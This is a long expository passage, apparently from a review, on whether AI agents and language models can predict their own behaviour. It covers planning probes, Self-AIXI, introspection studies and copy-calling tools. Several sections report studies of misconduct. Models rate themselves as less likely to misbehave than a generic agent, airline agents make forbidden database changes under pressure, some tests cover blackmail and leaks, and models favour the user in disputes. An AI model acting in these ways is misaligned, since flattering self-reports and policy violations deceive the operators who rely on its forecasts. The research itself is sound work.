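The researchers looked for this information with *linear probes*, very simple classifiers that read a network's activations. The main probes had only 160 parameters and read only the activations for the square they were making a prediction about. They predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes that read the board itself, so the information was probably already in the network and not worked out by the probe. When drawn on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets,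 although sometimes with a step missing.

The plans also improved as the agent did more computation. The researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate over those rounds. In some levels, the agent appeared to plan an obvious route, find that the route was blocked and replace it with a longer one.

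An agent may not use the information that a probe can accurately read from its activations, so Bush and colleagues changed the agent's plans to see whether its behaviour changed too. They built levels with a short and a long route, and altered the activations to represent "never" on the short route and a first move along the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent took the long route itself in 90% to 99% of cases, and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Random changes of the same size had these effects in 28% to 34% and 4% to 32% of cases, respectively.

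They also examined the agent at many points early in its training. The better the probes could decode its plans, the more extra levels it solved when given time to think, as one would expect if it was using that time to plan.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to represent its own future actions without being designed to, but not that it contains a reduced copy of itself. The network seems to extend its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to work on several parts at once. It therefore doesn't have to predict its own next action at each imagined step, which is what a rollout policy is for. The plan is also closer to an intention than to a forecast, since changing the plan changed what the agent did.

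The researchers report similar evidence for a different kind of network in Sokoban and for the same kind in a version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban may be especially favourable for this, because the network's layout matches the grid and the game rewards looking ahead.

### Self-AIXI

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero predict their own choices. They search through possible moves, train a network to predict which move the search will select, and use the network to guide the next search. According to *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, this works well in practice, but little theory explained when it leads to the best possible behaviour. The paper introduces an idealised agent, Self-AIXI, to fill this gap.

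Like AIXI, it considers every environment in a large class and weighs each by how well it fits the agent's history. But it predicts its own behaviour instead of searching exhaustively as AIXI does.

To make this prediction, it considers a class of possible policies that it might be following. Each policy π has a weight ω(π), and the weights add up to 1. The agent's prediction of its own next action *a*, after a history *h*, is the weighted average

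ζ(*a*|*h*) = Σ ω(π) π(*a*|*h*)

After the agent acts, it multiplies each policy's weight by π(*a*|*h*)/ζ(*a*|*h*), so policies that gave the action a high probability gain weight. This is Bayes' rule, with the agent's own actions as the evidence.

For example, suppose the database agent considers only two policies. A careful one investigates failed records 90% of the time and a hasty one 20% of the time, and they start with equal weights. The agent predicts a 55% chance that it will investigate. If it then investigates once, the careful policy's weight rises from 50% to 82%, and its predicted chance of investigating next time rises to 77%.

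Self-AIXI chooses its action as follows. Let *Q*(*h*, *a*) be the total reward it expects if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts, with later rewards counting for less. It takes the action with the highest *Q*:

π_S(*h*) = argmax *Q*(*h*, *a*)

This resembles Dewey's repair. The agent chooses freely for one step and predicts its own behaviour for the rest. The chosen action is at least as good as the average of the actions ζ predicts, so it is a small improvement. ζ then learns from a history that includes this action, and the next choice improves on the updated prediction. Over time, the agent may build up the results of a long search without doing one.

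The paper's main theorem states that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. Let *V*\* be the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve given the agent's beliefs about its environment, and let *V*_S be what Self-AIXI achieves under the same beliefs. Then

E[*V*\* − *V*_S] → 0

as the history gets longer, where the average is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in its true environment.

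The proof has three steps. If the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy, ζ learns to predict the agent's actions almost perfectly on the histories it really produces. The free choice at each step then gains almost nothing over ζ, because ζ already predicts that choice. Finally, a policy that can't gain much from changing one action must be close to the best policy overall. If the gain from one step is less than β, the total shortfall is less than

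β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

where γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the further away it is, and α comes from a condition on the agent's untried actions. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the shortfall is less than about 18β. As β shrinks to zero, so does the shortfall.

The theorem depends on three conditions. The true environment must be in the class that the agent considers, and the agent's own policy must be in its class of policies. The third condition, called being "sensible off-policy", is roughly that the shortfall after the agent's worst action isn't much greater than the shortfall after the action it does take. The ratio of the two can be at most 1 + α, which must be less than 1/γ, so the excess must be below about 11% when γ is 0.9. The authors conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases, but they don't prove it.

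A simple example shows why the theorem needs something like this. Suppose that every day an agent can either take 1 point or open a door, and that behind the door it can take 10 points or nothing. Its self-model gives only a 5% chance that it would take the 10 points, so opening the door seems worth 0.5, and the agent takes the 1 point every day. If it ever opened the door, it would compare the two options and take the 10 points. But because it never does, its history fits a policy that would take nothing behind the door just as well as one that would take the 10 points. The self-model is badly wrong about what the agent would do behind the door, even though it correctly predicts everything the agent actually does.

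The database agent could get stuck in the same way. If it declines every risky job because it expects to skip failed records, it will never find out whether that forecast was right.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, criticise the assumptions in the original proof as ad hoc and prove a similar result for Self-AIXI without the off-policy condition. Their result is slightly weaker because it shows only that the agent's performance eventually comes within some small margin of the best possible. Their own agent, AIQI, takes a random action with a small fixed probability at every step. In the door example, an agent that did this would sometimes open the door, take the 10 points and correct its self-model. Random actions could damage a company's billing records, so a developer would want the agent to explore on a test database.

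AIQI also has no separate model of its environment or its policy. It predicts only the total reward that will follow each action, given how it usually behaves, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Its forecast therefore includes the effects of its own later behaviour but doesn't show what that behaviour will be. An agent like this could learn that jobs with a locked database tend to go badly and still be unable to report that it skips records.

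The condition that the agent's own policy must be in its class of policies is hard to meet. Self-AIXI's policy depends on ζ, which is an average over the whole class, so the class has to contain a policy that is defined in terms of the class itself. Theorists call this the *grain of truth* problem. The original paper left open which interesting classes meet the condition. AIQI faces a version of the same problem.

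Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve it with reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that Dewey and Jessica discussed. They construct a self-predictive agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent. A real computer can approximate the agent's behaviour more and more closely, but there is no general way to know how close it is at any point. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly has an agent predict its own actions and its environment together, as parts of a single universe, and proves that these predictions become accurate under certain conditions. The same mathematics covers agents that predict one another.

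None of these ideal agents can run on a computer, but the authors of *Self-Predictive Universal AI* tested the central idea with a simple approximation. They started from an existing program that approximates AIXI by running 500 simulations before each action. In the original program, the simulated agent acts at random. In the self-predictive version, a statistical model of the agent's past actions chooses what the simulated agent does. The researchers ran each version once on five small tasks, for 10,000 steps each. These were the average rewards per step over the last 2,000:

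| Task | Random simulated actions | Self-predicted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Self-prediction helped in the first three tasks and made no significant difference in the last two, which were among the easier ones. The original program can also reach the best possible performance, but needs more data and computation. With only one run per task, some of the differences could be due to chance.

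Like the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, this one compares self-predicted actions with random ones. Random actions poorly predict what any competent player would do, so the advantage might come from imagining sensible actions rather than the agent's own. A better control would use the policy of a different agent that plays equally well, much as Stanton and colleagues compared a copy with one made from a different teacher. Weber and colleagues mention a pretrained rollout policy that might have served as this control, but they did not publish its results. In a game where every good player makes similar moves, the self-model and this control might do equally well. The database agent would benefit more from a model of itself specifically, because equally capable agents could differ in how often they skip failed records.

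## How well language models predict their own behaviour

A language model may already be able to predict its own behaviour when asked, in which case it wouldn't need a separate self-model. Some of this ability would come from general knowledge that another model would also have, since models learn from text that includes many descriptions of AI assistants. Researchers are more interested in *privileged access*, an advantage in predicting a system that comes from being that system rather than observing it. If the database agent has privileged access, it should be better at predicting whether it will skip the failed records than a different model that has studied its logs.

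### Training a model to predict its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested for privileged access by asking models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were given the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked for the next country. If the model would answer "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The researchers checked what the model would actually say by giving it the list in a separate session.

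The question was about a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical wording and just name a country. The model also had to reply without writing out any reasoning, because otherwise it could have written "Togo" and then read off the second letter. Other questions were about the first word of the answer, whether a number would be odd or even, and whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

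The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 such questions with the true answers, drawn from six datasets, and tested it on six others. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% and Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%. Part of the gain may come from learning to answer instead of refusing, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong prediction.

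They then trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. If self-prediction relied only on this record, the two models should do about equally well. In fact, each model had a clear advantage in predicting itself:

| Model to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of another model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
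| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

A difference in general ability can't explain the advantage in self-prediction, because GPT-4o and Llama each predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could. More data probably wouldn't have removed the advantage either, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 was an exception, with an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

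The training examples contained only the model's most likely answer, but the trained models also learned something about probabilities. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should predict a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". On lists of animals, Llama's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after it. Training on another model's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3 points. This is encouraging for the database agent, which needs a probability of skipping, although the effect was weaker for the other properties of Llama's answers.

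Another experiment tested whether a model's predictions change when its behaviour does. The researchers took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which involved questions about hypothetical behaviour. On new prompts where this training had changed GPT-4o's answer, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about the ethical stance of its answer, where a prediction has to match one or the other, 76% matched the new behaviour. A distilled copy would have kept predicting the old behaviour until someone retrained it.

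The models were poor at predicting properties that depend on more of the answer. Even after training, GPT-4o correctly predicted the third word of its answer only 8.8% of the time. In earlier experiments, the researchers had asked models to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of an answer, whether a film review would be positive, and whether they would be swayed if the user replied "Are you sure?". On most of these, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The "Are you sure?" question is the closest to the database agent's, because both concern how the model would respond to a complication. The training also did not consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge, such as one in which copies of a model have to coordinate their answers.

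### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suspect that the model internally computes the answer it would give, then extracts the property it was asked about. If someone asks for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the model might compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and extract the "u" in later ones. Because the model's predicted probabilities were fairly accurate, the researchers think it represents several possible answers and not just the most likely one.

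Self-simulation would explain why the predictions changed along with the behaviour, since the same parameters would produce both the answer and the prediction. It would also explain the failures on long answers. The name of a main character may depend on dozens of earlier words in the answer, and a model that can't write out intermediate steps would have to work out all those words before its first token. But the researchers measured only what the models wrote, so self-simulation is still a guess about what happens inside them.

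If the guess is right, the self-model is the full network rather than a reduced copy, so predicting the second letter of a word takes about as much computation as writing the word. Prediction would save the most computation on long tasks, where these models did worst.

### Similar models as predictors

A model might also have an advantage in predicting itself without any special access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Song and colleagues (2025) argue that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them in behaviour or design. A model resembles itself most of all, so self-prediction is the extreme case. Song and colleagues found no advantage beyond what would be expected from this resemblance.

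Suppose a model predicts a property of any model's answer, including its own, by working out its own answer and reading off the property. If it does this correctly 80% of the time, it will be right about itself 80% of the time. If another model's answer has the same property on 60% of prompts, the first model will be right about it roughly 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, ignoring errors that happen to match the other model's answer. For a close relative that agrees on 90% of prompts, the figure is 72%. The model predicts itself best even though it uses the same method in all three cases.

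Song and colleagues' explanation is compatible with both self-simulation and the experiment with changed behaviour, because the retrained GPT-4o resembles itself more than it resembles its earlier version. A good way to look for an advantage beyond similarity would be to use a nearly identical model for comparison. The comparison models in Binder and colleagues' experiments were less similar. The closest pair was probably GPT-4o predicting GPT-4, as OpenAI developed both.

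If the resemblance explanation is right, a reduced copy could predict the database agent's behaviour well without sharing its parameters, as long as the two behave similarly in the relevant situations. A slightly older version of the agent might predict its behaviour almost as well as the agent itself could.

### Self-modelling and introspection

Lindsey accepts that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do, and thinks this is because it has access to the concepts it has learned. But he calls this ability self-modelling, and reserves the word *introspection* for access to one's own current internal states. "If I saw this prompt, I would answer Togo" is a fact about the model, but the model could state it without representing anything about its own processing.

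By his criteria, an introspective report must be accurate and depend causally on the internal state it describes. That influence must be internal, so a report doesn't count if the model inferred its state from what it had already written. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, and not just put the state into words. In his example, researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love". If someone then asks what it is thinking about, it may say "I am thinking about love" without representing its own state, because it was already likely to say that word.

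In one experiment, Lindsey added the pattern of activity for a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. It sometimes reported noticing something before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

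Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether acting and self-prediction share a process. He asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model usually said it was an accident. It more often said it had meant to if he had added the pattern for "bread" to its activations while it was reading the sentence. Adding the pattern after the answer had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to judge whether it meant an answer partly from internal states it computed before answering. This suggests that acting and self-report can share information, though the model was reporting on a past answer, not predicting a future one.

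Lindsey describes an earlier study of how a model tells names it knows from names it doesn't. The mechanism for recognising a name appeared to operate separately from the ones that retrieve facts about the person, so such a model could say it knows about someone and then fail to produce anything about them. The database agent's forecast could go wrong in the same way if the mechanism that answers "would you skip the records?" is separate from the one that determines whether it skips them.

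### What counts as privileged access

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. The test must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could pass it using only the information in the input. The model must also use second-order representations, which are representations of its other representations. They read Binder and colleagues' results as meeting the first condition but not the second, because a model could make the predictions by simulating its own run.

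A model may be able to label its own internal activity correctly using only the input text. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. Correct labels seemed to show that the model could read its own activity. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input representations, before the model's first layer had processed them, and these did at least as well as the model. When they instead grouped sentences by a direction in the model's activity unrelated to their meaning, the model did little better than if it had always guessed the more common label.

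A similar problem appeared in a test of whether models know which of two conflicting beliefs is stronger, for example when a text claims that Rome is the capital of France. On one set of Llama labels, a classifier given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time, compared with 46% for the model itself.

Lindsey's injection experiment requires privileged access. But a model might notice only that its state is unusual, without recognising that someone has altered it. To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added trials that used the prompt, rather than changes to the activations, to push the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even after being told how prompting and injection differ. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models, so their findings don't directly refute Lindsey's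 result.

They also point out that accuracy alone doesn't show that the second condition is met. A one-line rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activity exceeded a threshold, and it might be right every time without representing anything about itself. They want future studies to include evidence of a separate second-order process inside the model, and cite work by Macar and colleagues (2026) as a first step.

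Song and colleagues instead say that a system introspects if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider without special knowledge could with the same amount of computation or less. This definition is close to what matters for a self-model. The database agent doesn't need second-order representations if a simulated answer correctly forecasts its behaviour, but asking the agent is pointless if an outside model can forecast that behaviour equally well with less computation.

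### Strangers to Themselves

Blandfort and Pawar measured weak self-reports in models that had no training in self-prediction. Their nine evaluations cover demographic bias, knowledge, giving in to pushback, choosing wrong answers for extra points, misuse of tools, lying under pressure, blackmail and similar misconduct, and two aspects of an airline agent's behaviour. Six of the twelve model entries are small or medium-sized models. The other six are three larger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning.

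Each evaluation consists of a set of situations. In the pushback test, the situations are school and university subjects, and the model predicts how often it will abandon a correct answer in each one. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject gets a correlation of zero. Llama-3.3-70B did this by predicting that it would never give in.

Because plain self-reports did so badly, the researchers gave the models more information, and at each level compared the self-predictions with answers that weren't about the model:

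| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, question about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Record of its own rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| Same record, read by a different model | 0.28 |
| Exact test items, question about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test items, question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
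| Exact test items, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself did not. With the exact items, the difference between the self question and the generic question was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any advantage from asking about the model itself is likely to be very small.

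The figure of 0.35 for other models' answers is less damaging than it looks because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison checks one model's answers about itself against each model's behaviour separately. Those answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. In preliminary data, models also gained nothing from reading their own record rather than another model's. Predictions from a model's own record correlated at 0.24 with its behaviour, compared with 0.25 when the same model predicted others from their records.

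Self-predictions may contain a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models. After the researchers controlled for that average, self-predictions made with the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's behaviour. This could be self-knowledge, or the model could be reading the items in ways that happen to add predictive information beyond the average.

There was also weak evidence of self-simulation in preliminary data from the knowledge test. A model's predictions about another named model correlated more strongly with the predicting model's own scores (0.28) than with the other model's (0.21). The model apparently worked out its own answers as it read the questions, and these influenced its prediction about the other model. But this was one of two tests on which models had also seemed to predict themselves best, and that advantage nearly vanished in the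 final data (0.43 against 0.40 on the knowledge test).

The larger models' self-reports were no better than the smaller models' on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison. The difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement with size remains possible.

### The noise ceiling

A low correlation might only mean that the measured rates are unreliable. With 20 questions in a subject, for example, a true rate of 30% would typically come out about 10 percentage points too high or too low. Even a perfect forecast of the true rates wouldn't match the measured rates exactly.

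Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated the *noise ceiling* for each combination of model and evaluation, which is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could be expected to reach. They excluded 15 of the 108 combinations because the ceiling was below about 0.71 or the model behaved identically in every situation. In the rest, self-prediction with the exact items typically reached about 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains only a small part of the shortfall.

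The ceiling also helps to estimate how much there is for self-knowledge to add. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and let *c* be the ceiling. The share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model is about

1 − (*r*/*c*)²

With *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9, the share is 56%. In the knowledge test it was only about 4%, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly have beaten the average of the other models. For the airline agent's policy violations it was about 97%, which makes the failure of self-prediction there more informative. However, the estimate is an upper limit and depends on which other models are in the comparison.

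The researchers fixed their methods and wrote down their expectations before scoring the final test data. Nine of the thirteen expectations held, and another held partly. One that held was that the self and generic questions would give nearly equal results.

### The flattering bias

Asking models about themselves rather than a generic agent did change the general level of their answers. On harmful behaviours, they rated themselves 15 points lower than a generic agent when given only a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact items. With only a description, the gap was largest, at 32 points, for choosing wrong answers to gain points. In the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, models given only a description rated themselves 7 points higher. So the bias is towards answers that would look good, not just towards low numbers.

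The wording of the answers suggests one reason. When asked "would you", models tended to state a rule, such as "I would not", and predict exactly zero, whereas the same models estimated a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. When Blandfort and Pawar compared the two kinds of answer on the same test items, the model predicted zero for itself and a higher number for a generic agent in 27% of pairs, and did the reverse in 3%.

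A user who asks the database agent whether it would skip failed records may therefore get its policy on skipping rather than how often it skips them. Asking about a generic agent reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Models given only a description underestimated their own rate of misusing tools under pressure by 42 points, and their estimates for a generic agent were still 35 points below the measured rate. The researchers added the comparison of levels after seeing the results, so it is more exploratory than their main tests.

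### Agentic tasks

Of the nine evaluations, the airline one most resembles the database job. The model plays a customer-service agent with tools that can change a reservation database, and a simulated customer keeps pressing it to do something the company's policy forbids. The model attempted each task eight times, with up to 40 steps per attempt, and the researchers recorded how often it made a forbidden change.

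None of the main methods predicted these violations well. The correlation was 0.01 for plain self-report, 0.11 for self-prediction with the exact items, and −0.09 for the average behaviour of other models, which was the best predictor overall. But the final test contained only seven tasks per model. Two unrelated lists of seven numbers often have a correlation of 0.4 or more in either direction, so these figures are very uncertain even after averaging over models.

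The "exact items" also contain less information about the situation in agentic evaluations than in single questions. The model sees the whole situation in the pushback test, but in the airline test it sees only the opening state and has to guess what the customer and the tools will do. A poor forecast could therefore come from a poor world model. The database agent would have the same difficulty if it didn't know that a few thousand records would fail.

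Another problem was that some of the larger models misbehaved too rarely to test. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 showed no misconduct in any of the 24 situations involving blackmail, leaks or letting someone die. A correlation can't measure how accurately a model predicts its own rate of misconduct when that rate is zero in every situation. The researchers also couldn't tell whether these models had recognised the situations as tests.

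For the models that did misbehave in those 24 situations, running them on newly written stand-in scenarios predicted their behaviour far better (a correlation of 0.56) than asking them to predict it on the exact items (0.18). The correlation for stand-in scenarios fell to 0.27 when the program that wrote them could see the originals. The program then copied the originals' format, such as an email inbox, but rarely recreated the pressure that led to misconduct. In a test scenario for the database agent, presenting the same difficult choice therefore matters more than having file names that look right.

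### Training on one's own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge into four models. They first measured each model's tendency to say yes by comparing how often it endorsed a behaviour when "yes" meant endorsement with how often it did so when "no" meant endorsement. This tendency differs a good deal between models, so general knowledge about AI assistants doesn't help much to predict it. They then trained each model on example questions, together with how many times out of 100 it had answered yes to questions of that kind.

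All four models became better at predicting their own tendency on 40 new categories of question. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama-3.3-70B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But the training also changed the tendency itself, by an average of about 27 percentage points for Llama and 4 for DeepSeek. The record a model had learned from was therefore partly out of date by the end of its training. Repeating the measurement and the training might make the record match the behaviour, but the researchers ran only one round.

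Training can also change a model's behaviour, which makes progress in self-prediction easy to overestimate. After training, Gemma-4-31B's plain self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41. But training also made Gemma more typical, so the average behaviour of other models became a better predictor of Gemma by 0.12. The remaining 0.29 might reflect self-knowledge. The corresponding figure for Llama was 0.09, and there was no consistent gain on knowledge or pushback.

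### Why the results differ

An obvious difference between the positive and negative studies is that Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while the main tests in *Strangers to Themselves* used no such training. To see how much this matters, Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training on four newer models. It again improved accuracy on questions about single answers, from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-30B, compared with about 43% for always giving the most common answer. But the correlation between plain self-reports and behaviour barely rose, from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

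So the property being predicted seems to matter at least as much as training. Blandfort and Pawar offer what they call an interpretation of this. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about how it will respond, so training only has to connect that information to the prediction. A rate across many situations is determined by the parameters but isn't present in any single run, so the model would have to run on many cases to find it. Training can only teach the model to associate a type of question with a number, which would explain why the gains didn't carry over to other types. They propose looking for the rates directly in a model's activations, but haven't done so.

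Models do seem able to report some of their broad tendencies. Lindsey describes experiments in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risky choices, and the models then called themselves risk-seeking. In others, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to weigh the features of a choice in a particular way, and the models could state the weights. In both cases, a single newly trained rule governed all the decisions. *Strangers to Themselves* instead required a model to know how its behaviour varied across situations, and nobody had deliberately trained that variation into it. The reports about risk and weights may also come from stored knowledge, without the model examining how it decides.

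The choice of comparison model affects the size of the advantage, but it can't explain the whole disagreement. Comparing Llama with a near-twin instead of GPT-4o might have reduced Llama's 17-point lead in predicting its own behaviour. But on the questions in *Strangers to Themselves*, comparison models from different developers did about as well as the model itself. None of these studies trained a near-twin on the same record to predict rates, which would show whether privileged access helps with such predictions.

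The database agent's question combines the features that made self-prediction hardest. It is about a rate, and the decision comes hours into a task, after events the agent can only partly foresee. The agent could improve its chances of predicting correctly by considering one fully specified moment, with the error messages and the locked database written out, and predicting only its next action. A developer should check such predictions against real runs and against the predictions of a similar model before relying on them.

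## Language models that call copies of themselves

A developer can let a language model run a copy of itself on a hypothetical case instead of predicting its own behaviour unaided. This is usually a fresh-context copy, which has all of the main system's parameters but receives only the text that the caller passes to it. Each token the copy generates takes about as much computation as one from the main system, though the copy has less text to process. If the database agent has a history of 100,000 tokens and sends a query of 500, the copy processes only those 500.

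### The steps of a call

The program that carries out an agent's commands can also start the copy. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this program the *harness*. It builds the prompts and processes the answers too. In the database case, a call would go like this:

1. The main system reads the job description and writes a request to use the copying tool.
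2. The request contains the query, which might describe the locked database and the 4,000 failing records and ask for the next action.
3. The harness pauses the main system and starts the same model on the query alone.
4. The copy writes until it finishes, and the harness adds its answer, the report, to the main system's text.
5. The main system carries on writing. It can follow the report or override it.

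*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the same process as a stack of frames. A call adds a frame that contains only the query, and the model works on that frame alone. When it returns an answer, the frame disappears and the answer is added to the end of the caller's text. If the copy writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and returns the word "investigate", the caller's text grows by one word.

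The caller has to put everything relevant into the query, and the copy has to include everything useful in its report. A copy asked "what would you do if some records failed?" may only state a rule, as models often do in direct self-reports. If the query instead describes the situation and asks for the next command, the copy has to make the decision.

### Answering without knowing race and gender

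Christian and Mazor tested most of these steps separately, using the yes-or-no decisions described earlier. There were 65 decisions about people, each posed with every combination of two genders and four races, which gave 520 prompts. They measured log-odds in *logits*. A shift of 1.34 logits multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 3.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 79%. A shift of 3.85 logits would raise it to 98%.

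Without a tool, these were the average distances from the true blinded answers, which the models gave when the text left out race and gender:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you hadn't known | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only a redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

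Every instruction made the answers less like the blinded ones, and asking directly for the hypothetical answer made them differ most. Differences in logits can exaggerate the practical effect, though. Going from 5 to 10 logits raises the chance of "yes" only from 99.3% to 99.995%, so the average logits don't show how many decisions would change.

In the last row, the models could see the correct redacted text. With it, their answers no longer differed systematically by race or gender, but they were still poor predictions of the answers the models gave when they had seen only that text.

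The researchers then gave both models a tool that runs a prompt on a fresh-context copy. They described it as using "the exact same model version as yourself". The models almost never used it when the prompt contained no race or gender, and rarely when they had no instruction about bias (0% of the time for Qwen and 3% for GPT-4.1). "Do not discriminate" had no more effect, with rates of 1% and 0%. The other two instructions led to more calls, but many of the queries were faulty:

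| | Qwen, "ignore" | Qwen, "if you didn't know" | GPT-4.1, "ignore" | GPT-4.1, "if you didn't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the tool | 30% | 8% | 24% | 35% |
| Query stated the race | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Query stated the gender | 16% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Query had gendered pronouns | 78% | 65% | 33% | 18% |

Some queries also left out the question. Even ignoring this problem, GPT-4.1 sent a query free of gendered pronouns in only about 29% of the "if you didn't know" cases (0.35 × 0.82), and Qwen in about 3%. The weakest steps were therefore deciding to call the copy and writing the query.

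To study the last step alone, Christian and Mazor wrote correct queries themselves and placed them in the conversation as if the model had sent them. They then showed the model a report of "yes" or "no" and measured how it answered. If the copy says "yes" with probability *b*, and the caller says "yes" with probability *y* after a "yes" report and *n* after a "no" report, the caller's overall probability of "yes" is

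*by* + (1 − *b*)*n*

For example, with *b* = 90%, *y* = 95% and *n* = 10%, it is 86.5%. A caller that always follows the report has *y* = 100% and *n* = 0%, so it reproduces the copy's probabilities exactly.

Both models mostly followed the report. This brought their answers closer to the blinded answers than any other intervention or no instruction did, and it removed the significant differences between demographic groups. The result shows what a caller does with a good report, but it doesn't measure how well the models would have done with their own queries.

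The test is also unusually favourable to calling a copy. The researchers defined the true answer as the model's response to the redacted text, and a correctly called copy receives that same text, so the report could hardly be wrong. The test creates its hypothetical situation by deleting words, but the database agent has to add two hours of events that haven't happened yet.

Christian and Mazor argue that calling a copy may keep its advantage over imagining the answers as models improve. A larger model might be better at imagining its own answers, but it also has a larger model to imagine, whereas a copy grows along with the caller. The calls also leave a written record, so a developer can see what the caller asked, what the copy answered and whether the caller followed that answer.

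### When the caller overrides the report

A second experiment used 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes straight after a meal. Each prompt contained both sides' accounts in full, and the researchers varied only the order and which side they labelled as the user's. Labelling a side as the user's raised the log-odds that Qwen would favour it by 16.10, which multiplies the odds by about ten million. For GPT-4.1, the increase was 9.34. The models were still significantly biased when told to ignore who the user was or to answer as if they didn't know. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 favoured the other party by 5.94 logits.

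Qwen almost never called the tool here. GPT-4.1 called it in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, most often when nobody had asked the model to avoid bias, but its queries often lacked necessary information. The researchers again supplied correct queries, replacing "my side" and "their side" with random letters.

Qwen followed the copy's verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. Their bias became much smaller than under any instruction alone, though it remained significant. Both followed the verdict more often when it favoured the user. Qwen did so in 94% of those cases and 89% otherwise, and GPT-4.1 in 83% and 76%. The difference was not significant for Qwen under the "ignore" instruction or for GPT-4.1 when told not to be sycophantic. Qwen's overall 85% can't be an average of 94% and 89%, so those figures may not cover the same cases.

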